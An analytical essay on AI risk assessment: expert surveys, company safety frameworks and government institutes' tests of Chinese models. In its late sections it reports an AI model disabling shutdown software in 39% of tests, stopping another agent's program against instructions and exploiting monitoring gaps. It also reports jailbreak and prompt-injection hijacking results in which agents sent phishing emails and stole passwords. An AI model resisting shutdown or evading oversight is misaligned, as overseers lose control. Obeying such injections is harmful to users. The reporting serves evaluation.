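The 2023 survey, part of a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016, covers people who publish at leading AI conferences, most of whom do not specialise in risk. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. As in earlier surveys, respondents also gave very different answers to questions about "high level machine intelligence" and the "full automation of labor", though the two milestones sound alike.

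The press then made the outcome sound worse than the one researchers had considered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question behind that figure also covered disempowerment, which people could survive.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), more than half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers had not necessarily become more worried, since one wording of the question had already produced 51% the year before. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and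 catastrophic risk* (November 2026), Sandle reported on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could support that policy even if they thought the chance of disaster was small.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, LEAP, of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

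The two groups nearly agreed on timing, and the superforecasters expected the change slightly sooner. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research as a reason for caution about their own figures. It found that experts in a subject often give far higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Similar dates do not show whether that gap has closed, because people who expect powerful AI in the same year can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

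IST's security panel expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their panel's dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower bar. The FRI dates, published three months before IST's report, are some 15 years later. The definitions account for part of the difference, because matching the best tenth of professionals in every occupation is harder than matching people in general. Still, the IST report should have included both comparisons, and two of its four authors work at FRI.

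Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most LEAP forecasts also fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. The panel still expected major advances. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics.

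A strict definition can also lower an estimate, as in LEAP. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The chance that all of these happen cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. A commenter on the announcement argued that FRI had misreported what the scenario question measured, so the 23% should be read with particular caution.

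### Funders and summaries

IST ran its survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, its partner on the project. The nonprofit published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues say that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data or the analysis. Two bank employees are among the study's many co-authors.

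The bank's study has higher figures for catastrophe than the campaigners' survey, the opposite of what would be expected if funders decided results. IST also published its panel's low estimates of extinction, which do not help a campaign against superintelligence. The two studies used different questions, so this is a weak test, but it gives no support to the idea that either funder dictated the answers.

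Any slant is easier to find in the summaries. IST's executive summary leaves out the extinction result. It describes as striking that 61% of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable put the risk at or above that level. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people. It also includes the 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. Only 45% put the risk above their limit, yet a heading in the appendix says that "most experts" did. The foreword says that the panel's preferred balance between speed and safety tilts towards caution, but 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, a difference of about three people.

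The full report includes these figures, so IST did not hide them. But the claims are stronger in the summary than in the results, and most readers will see only the summary. Claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002 were also stronger in the public account than in the secret one.

Saeri and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they state their financial threshold, than in their discussion. There they argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable, and cite American guidelines for dams. Engineers can estimate the risk of a dam failing from its construction, its condition and the record of other dams, but the panel's figures, as the team says, summarise belief and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

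### Influence, self-selection or knowledge

Neither team published its results by employer, so readers can't tell whether Pentagon staff answered differently from diplomats, or company staff from academics. IST lists the agencies where its respondents had served and says that views of AI's greatest opportunity differed by professional background, but it gives no figures for those differences.

The Delphi team counted its experts by type of organisation but did not compare the groups' ratings. Of the 227 experts whose affiliation it lists, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at companies developing the most advanced AI. Readers would have learned little about those companies from a comparison, because only 44% of the whole panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. At that rate, perhaps four of the nine rated that risk.

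Alexander notes that the researchers in the 2024 survey were mostly academics with no company affiliation, and uses this to defend the companies as sincere. The survey does show that serious concern exists well outside the companies. To show that outsiders are as concerned as insiders, he would also need the insiders' answers to the same question.

The evidence for self-selection is much stronger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably includes too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. In their panel, 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities. The foreword suggests that the sample was large enough to avoid bias in either direction, but recruiting more people through the same networks would not reduce the bias. The Delphi team accepted self-nominated experts and took severity ratings only from people who claimed expertise in the risk they were rating.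 People who have spent years working on a danger probably know more about it, but they probably also chose it because it seemed serious.

Selection can have a large effect on estimates of AI risk, as an audience at Harvard shows. Before a public event there on AI and human extinction, attendees answered nearly the same question that AI researchers had answered in 2023. Their median answer was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The attendees had no common employer, but they had all chosen to come. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives other possible reasons for the gap. The organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" development to the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey.

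The expert panels are also not fully separate. Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of IST's report, co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of that study's co-authors served on its panel. If a few such people move between projects, similar findings from two institutions are not fully independent confirmation. The agencies that counted Soviet missiles had a similar problem because they shared the same thin evidence.

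Differences in knowledge surely explain some of the disagreement. Former intelligence officers know more about what hostile states want, and AI researchers know more about what the models can do. But after three rounds of exchanging reasons in short anonymous comments, the Delphi panel still disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. This suggests that the experts also started from different assumptions, though differences in knowledge could still be the whole explanation, because a few lines of comment can't pass on what someone has learned over a career.

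In Murphy and colleagues' analysis of LEAP, about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. That uncertainty would remain even if all the experts worked at the same institution, so influence, self-selection and knowledge together could explain at most the disagreement between them.

Neither report provides direct evidence that employers changed anyone's estimate, though some of IST's respondents described how outside interests could influence officials. They said the government lacks people who can test AI systems, so it depends on what companies tell it. One wrote that this lets companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". LEAP surveys its panel every month, so it might eventually provide better evidence. If enough members moved between universities,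 government and AI companies, researchers could compare their forecasts before and after the move.

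## The dangers that AI companies agree to track

Besides informing the government, AI companies decide which dangers to look for in their own models. Many publish these decisions in a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and describes what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

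A company that adds a danger to its framework has to test for it and may have to delay a product, so frameworks are better evidence than taxonomies of which dangers a company is prepared to act on.

### How a framework works

A typical entry names a danger, sets a capability threshold, describes the tests and promises a response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical weapons as one danger. A model crosses the "High" threshold if it could help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI runs automated tests of what the model knows about five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to its release. If the score passes a preset level, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, can declare the threshold crossed or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments.

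OpenAI promises not to release a model above the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Above the Critical threshold, where a model could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, it promises to stop development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. The advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's senior leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

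These promises have exceptions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that it announces the change, judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the rival. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026, and now promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. The company argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument may be sound, but it would be just as useful to a company that simply wanted to keep going.

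A company can also exceed its own threshold and release the model anyway. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2025 framework in which Elon Musk's company xAI set a 50% limit on how often its models could be dishonest on a test. A week later, xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. xAI has since replaced the framework.

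### Who tracks what

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework and a separate document that meets legal requirements. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework. Companies can also sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. METR (2025) published a template based on the code, with four main categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

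Anthropic said in December 2025 that its legal document covered cyberattacks and nuclear threats, for which its voluntary policy has no thresholds. The table also draws on OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*; Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026); Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and the framework that xAI (2026) published in June. The table compares only the five companies best known for their models, so it omits the chipmaker Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*.

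| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Legal document only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misaligned AI | Yes | Legal document; under study in its own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Not separately |
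| Manipulation | No | Legal document only | Yes, "exploratory" | No | Yes |
| Job loss, concentration of power, surveillance, military use, emotional dependence | No | No | No | No | No |

All five companies track biological weapons, and all five have some commitment on cyberattacks and loss of control. This agreement is weaker evidence than five separate judgements would be, because the companies borrow from one another and from regulators. OpenAI says that its criteria for choosing dangers were partly inspired by Meta's framework and that its internal reports resemble Anthropic's. xAI (2025) wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with California's law and named two categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later it followed the European code and listed harmful manipulation as a separate category.

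No company has a category for any of the five dangers in the last row. Anthropic comes closest to covering concentration of power. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power", but that phrase usually refers to states and does not obviously include an AI company that becomes too powerful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's turn towards military use as an emerging harm. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its choice of reviewers and questions deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' choice of dangers.

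### Persuasion leaves one list and joins another

OpenAI used to track persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. In April 2025 it removed persuasion and adopted five tests for which dangers to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. "Net new" means that nobody could have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.

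OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others, including Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, criticising it.

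By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The company said the threshold put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

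The companies disagreed less than their lists suggest. Google DeepMind still called its threshold exploratory in April 2026. It also advised against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, reasoning that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI gave a similar reason for removing persuasion from its list.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly disagree about whether to test a model for manipulation before releasing it. OpenAI prefers to watch for abuse afterwards. An influence campaign's success depends on its audience, fake accounts and access to social networks, which a laboratory test can't reproduce well. But monitoring can only catch a campaign that has already begun. It also gives OpenAI no result that would oblige it to hold a model back, whereas Google DeepMind has at least committed to looking for one.

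OpenAI returned to manipulation in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) included harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. The document explains how OpenAI's practices fit the California law and the European code. For the other three categories, it describes tiers of increasingly dangerous capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, it has no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and still relies mainly on monitoring after release. OpenAI also said that the *Preparedness Framework*, which does not include persuasion, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

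OpenAI's stated view of the danger had therefore hardly changed, but the legal requirements had. The same is probably true of xAI, which added manipulation as a category only when it adopted the European code's list. A reader without the earlier versions might have taken both additions as evidence that the companies had become more worried about manipulation.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to be considering its own commercial persuasion. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". That definition would not cover a company that designed a chatbot to keep lonely users talking.

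### Scoring the frameworks

Companies may also miss dangers because they do not look beyond their lists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it oversees the whole process. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning.

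Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, but only 47% for identifying risks, where the median was 16%. A company could therefore learn only a limited amount from its competitors about finding new dangers.

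Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unidentified risks. They concentrated on familiar categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and did not define a process for noticing others. One such process is open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm without working from a fixed list of harms. The companies' lists of dangers are therefore better evidence of what they already feared than of what a wide search would find. Google DeepMind has since written that it considers a wide range of risks and keeps assessing whether to add domains, but it describes its sources of information in more detail than its search process.

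Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. They checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also worked at SaferAI, an organisation that presses for stricter risk management, and their benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. Low scores were likely because they judged a young industry by standards that nuclear power and aviation had developed over decades. Their finding on unknown risks depends less on the benchmark, because anyone can check whether the frameworks include a process for identifying such risks. The scores are now partly out of date, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have published new versions of their frameworks.

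### Hard to test or awkward to admit?

One explanation for the omissions is that companies track the dangers they can test for and fix. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons supports this. In April 2025 it moved them from its tracked list to its "research categories", a list of dangers that need more study. It said that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The danger is obviously severe, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to play it down. The same explanation fits concentration of power, because testing a single model cannot show who will control the most powerful models or what they will do with them.

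The other explanation, close to Franklin's, is that companies omit harms that come from their products working as sold. This would explain why OpenAI did not put persuasion in its research categories with nuclear weapons. If measurement had been the only difficulty, persuasion would naturally have gone there. OpenAI also says it studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, so it evidently thinks it can measure something relevant to dependence, but dependence is on neither list.

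Scale could make such a harm severe even if it were rare. If a chatbot with 500 million users caused grave injury to one in every 100,000, it would injure 5,000 people, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI could reply that the harm would be gradual and that it could change the chatbot once it noticed. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable therefore excludes most slow harms, whatever their size.

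Job loss shows the effect of the same rule. If two million people each lost $60,000 a year in wages for two years, they would lose $240 billion. This might count as severe economic damage, although their employers would have saved some or all of the money. Governments could compensate the workers, so the harm would not be irremediable. It makes sense to treat a pandemic differently, because nobody can recall a virus. But the rule also means that OpenAI does not have to track many of the harms that a successful product would cause gradually.

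Testability is a weaker explanation for leaving out surveillance and military use, because a company could measure how well a model picks out individuals in camera footage or identifies targets. Under Google DeepMind's definition of misuse, though, an army or police force that buys such a service legally would normally be a customer, not a threat actor. The companies may sincerely believe that elected governments should decide these questions. They also want the contracts, and either motive would lead them to leave these uses off their lists.

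The strongest evidence against the commercial explanation is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track AI that automates AI research, a capability they want for themselves. They therefore do not leave out every danger connected with their own ambitions. OpenAI promises to stop development if a model reaches the Critical level before the company has specified adequate safeguards, though at the High level it requires only better security. Testability is a much better explanation than commercial interest for why OpenAI does not track nuclear weapons, but commercial interest is at least a plausible part of the reason why no company tracks dependence or military use. If companies developed reliable tests for dependence and still did not track it, the commercial explanation would become much more convincing.

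The companies' simpler reply is that they never meant the lists to be complete. Anthropic writes that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and covers the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. The company deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind and Meta also say that their frameworks complement other work. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the omission of job loss from the lists as proof that companies think it harmless. A short list can also focus a company's attention, whereas a framework that covered every social problem might not commit the company to anything specific.

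But a usage policy mainly restricts customers, and research on social effects does not by itself oblige a company to delay a model. Dangers outside a framework therefore usually lack its most useful feature, a threshold that triggers a promised response. The law may also encourage companies to keep their lists short, because each danger they add voluntarily may add legal risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

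The companies' choices can also influence what the law requires. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would oblige frontier developers to test for four categories of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. The proposal would bind Anthropic too and authorize a government agency to act on the results, so it is more than an attempt to avoid regulation. If Congress adopted it, however, categories that companies had already chosen to track would become the legal minimum, and legislators would have to address surveillance or emotional dependence separately.

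## Government AI institutes and their tests of Chinese models

Governments also test frontier models, through institutes that have no models to sell. Such an institute could in principle choose which dangers to study with less regard to commerce than an AI company does, but it answers to politicians. In 2025 the British and US governments gave their institutes new names and new instructions. This is close to a natural experiment, where researchers compare results before and after an outside event changes one factor. If instructions shape threat assessments, the institutes' publications should have moved in the direction of the new instructions.

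The experiment is imperfect because the models changed in the same year. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and any testing institute would probably have paid more attention to Chinese models afterward. Comparing the two countries helps because their institutes dealt with the same Chinese models under different instructions.

### Two new mandates

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work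 with the Home Office.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement printed in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described security risks as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Announcing a new focus while denying any change could please a security conference without alarming the institute's scientists. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department dealt with bias. The government's main team of model testers would not look for it, though the government was not calling bias harmless.

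Loss of control remained part of the British institute's mandate. In both the statement and the letter, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government must not ignore this possibility. The institute's official page, *AI Security Institute*, still describes its mission as building a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without limiting these to security risks.

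The UK AI Security Institute continued to research dangers other than weapons and crime. Its home page, *The AI Security Institute (AISI)*, features large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework two months after the institute changed its name.

AI Now (2025), a research institute often critical of the technology industry, objected to UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, where the systems' own weaknesses could threaten national security. When the UK government announced the institute's new name in February, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, and said it wanted similar agreements with other leading companies. This was an ordinary conflict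 of interest, because the department that ran the tests was also seeking agreements with the companies it tested. UK AISI has since moved to the Cabinet Office, and since September 2026 its vice-chair has also been security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American mandate changed more. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old US institute's job as understanding the risks inherent in AI systems and offering ways to reduce them. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. The office took its present name in autumn 2026, when the Trump administration began calling AI "Super Intelligence", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate.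 The office concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with adversaries' systems, tracks the adoption of foreign ones, and looks for foreign influence and hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' models. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

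The word "demonstrable" tends to lower the priority of loss of control, since nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control before it happens, but it could also be a reasonable demand for evidence. The wording on hidden behaviour is harder to defend as neutral, because the mandate mentions backdoors and covert behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. A hidden fault in a popular American model would probably affect more Americans.

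Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie described the old core mission as continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

CAISI's publications give each of them some support. The old institute's entries on NIST's list of the office's work include draft guidelines, a joint pre-release test of a model with Britain, and the first meeting of an international network of institutes. After the change, CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. But it also drafted guidance on measuring uplift and on handling incidents during AI training, and its researchers wrote about models that cheat in evaluations. It also kept testing American models.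 CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and says CAISI had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directives.

The greatest change was in which models' faults the public could read about. CAISI's published assessments name a Chinese model and describe its weaknesses, while American models appear mainly as the standard for comparison.

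### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST published the results on 30 September 2025.

CAISI's strongest result is on jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With one common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which attackers plant instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation. The claim that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack is less informative than the jailbreaking result because readers can't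 see the size of the gap without both rates.

Part of the gap may come from what CAISI compares. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, explains the method more fully. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can copy, and runs them on its own servers with no added protection. It tests the safeguards of closed American models through cloud services, with the developers' filters switched on. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on security.

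If CAISI used the same method in 2025, its figures would be a fair guide for a business planning to run DeepSeek on its own computers, but less reliable for someone using DeepSeek's app. The closest match for DeepSeek would have been gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the test, but the published summary gives no separate security figures for it.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Nobody ran the equivalent test for American official narratives, so the result cannot show which country's models are more slanted overall. Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's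 R1-0528 agreed about as often in Chinese. At least with Kimi, then, an American who writes in English will see the model agree with party talking points much less often than a Chinese speaker will.

The remaining findings concern competition more than danger. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. CAISI's figures on Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 did.

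Lutnick's statement in the release went well beyond these measurements. He said that American AI "dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one Chinese company's models and no French or Canadian ones, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general. His claim that American AI dominates also weakens his claim that foreign AI is dangerous, because a model that is worse at cyber tasks is less useful to an attacker. Its weak defences mainly endanger the people who depend on it. High cost and poor performance are reasons to buy another product, and the Commerce Department has an interest in selling American ones.

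Axios soon quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. A Washington consultant called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", after the telecoms company that American officials had long treated as a security threat. The hijacking result is a reasonable argument for LaHood's bill, whoever published it, because an official's AI agent may have access to government files, but the price of GPT-5-mini is not an argument for the ban.

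### A Chinese group's tests of DeepSeek

Thirteen months later, a Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran different tests on a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. After a warning that shutdown was near, the model disabled the software intended to shut it down in 39% of tests. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it did so in 2%.

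The drop affects how to interpret the 39%. A model trying to preserve itself would presumably resist regardless of its instructions. This model nearly always obeyed a direct order, so it seems more likely that it puts its unfinished task first unless told not to. The Fangcun researchers blamed its "drive to finish the job". That is still a safety problem, since users will not always think to give the order. Explicit instructions did not always work either. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

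Fangcun also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and would follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, but that it was safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The figures AsiaOne gives don't include rates for American models, so they cannot show that DeepSeek is worse than its rivals at accepting shutdown.

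CAISI's 2025 release contained nothing comparable on shutdown. CAISI tested what an outsider could make DeepSeek do, while Fangcun also tested what a model would do on its own. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab differed in the same way in 2025. However, CAISI and Fangcun tested different models more than a year apart, and interest in agents that resist control had grown everywhere in the meantime.

National loyalty would not predict Fangcun's findings. The group publicly criticised a popular Chinese model, which AsiaOne calls unusual for a Chinese group. Fangcun says it received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and used the same public service as other customers. Its core members come from Tsinghua University, whose researchers also founded Z.ai, a competitor of DeepSeek. That link could raise suspicions of bias, but it isn't evidence of whether the 39% is right.

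### The capture reading against CAISI's later reports

To test whether CAISI's findings are captured, we need a prediction that could fail. Lutnick's statement supplies one. If CAISI's measurements follow the Commerce Department's interests, they should keep showing that Chinese models are well behind, expensive and insecure. CAISI's next four assessments give a mixed result:

| Chinese model | As predicted | Against the prediction |
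|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Behind leading American models; heavily censored in Chinese | Largely uncensored in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Helps to build cyberattacks; answers more sensitive biology questions | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
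| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with UK AISI) | 32% on an attack benchmark, against 76% for top American models | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

The eight-month figure for V4 Pro depends on a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory. CAISI gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). If capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the values that best fitted 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks, then looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's capability. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

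The lag therefore depends on the mix of tests. On three mathematics benchmarks V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. It fell far behind on hacking puzzles (32% to 71%), porting software between programming languages (44% to 78%) and abstract reasoning (46% to 79%). CAISI built the hacking and software benchmarks itself, and it estimated the hacking score from only some of the puzzles. But it kept the software benchmark private so that no developer could train on it, and V4 Pro narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on that test. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that CAISI built tests that Chinese models would fail.

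Britain's institute, UK AISI, provides a partial check on CAISI's findings. On cyber tasks, it found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with a model from four months earlier. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had no ties, but UK AISI has no mandate to promote American technology.

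Lutnick's department had publicised a September 2025 finding that DeepSeek cost more than its American equivalent. Eight months later CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI explained that it chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that was neither much worse on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per unit of text. CAISI could have avoided this result by leaving cost out of the evaluation.

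CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, are harder to explain by institutional capture, because the model did well on the kind of test that had made DeepSeek look worst. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and for each model used the most effective of 31 public attacks. None hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system invented new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, but less time than the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the best public jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it.

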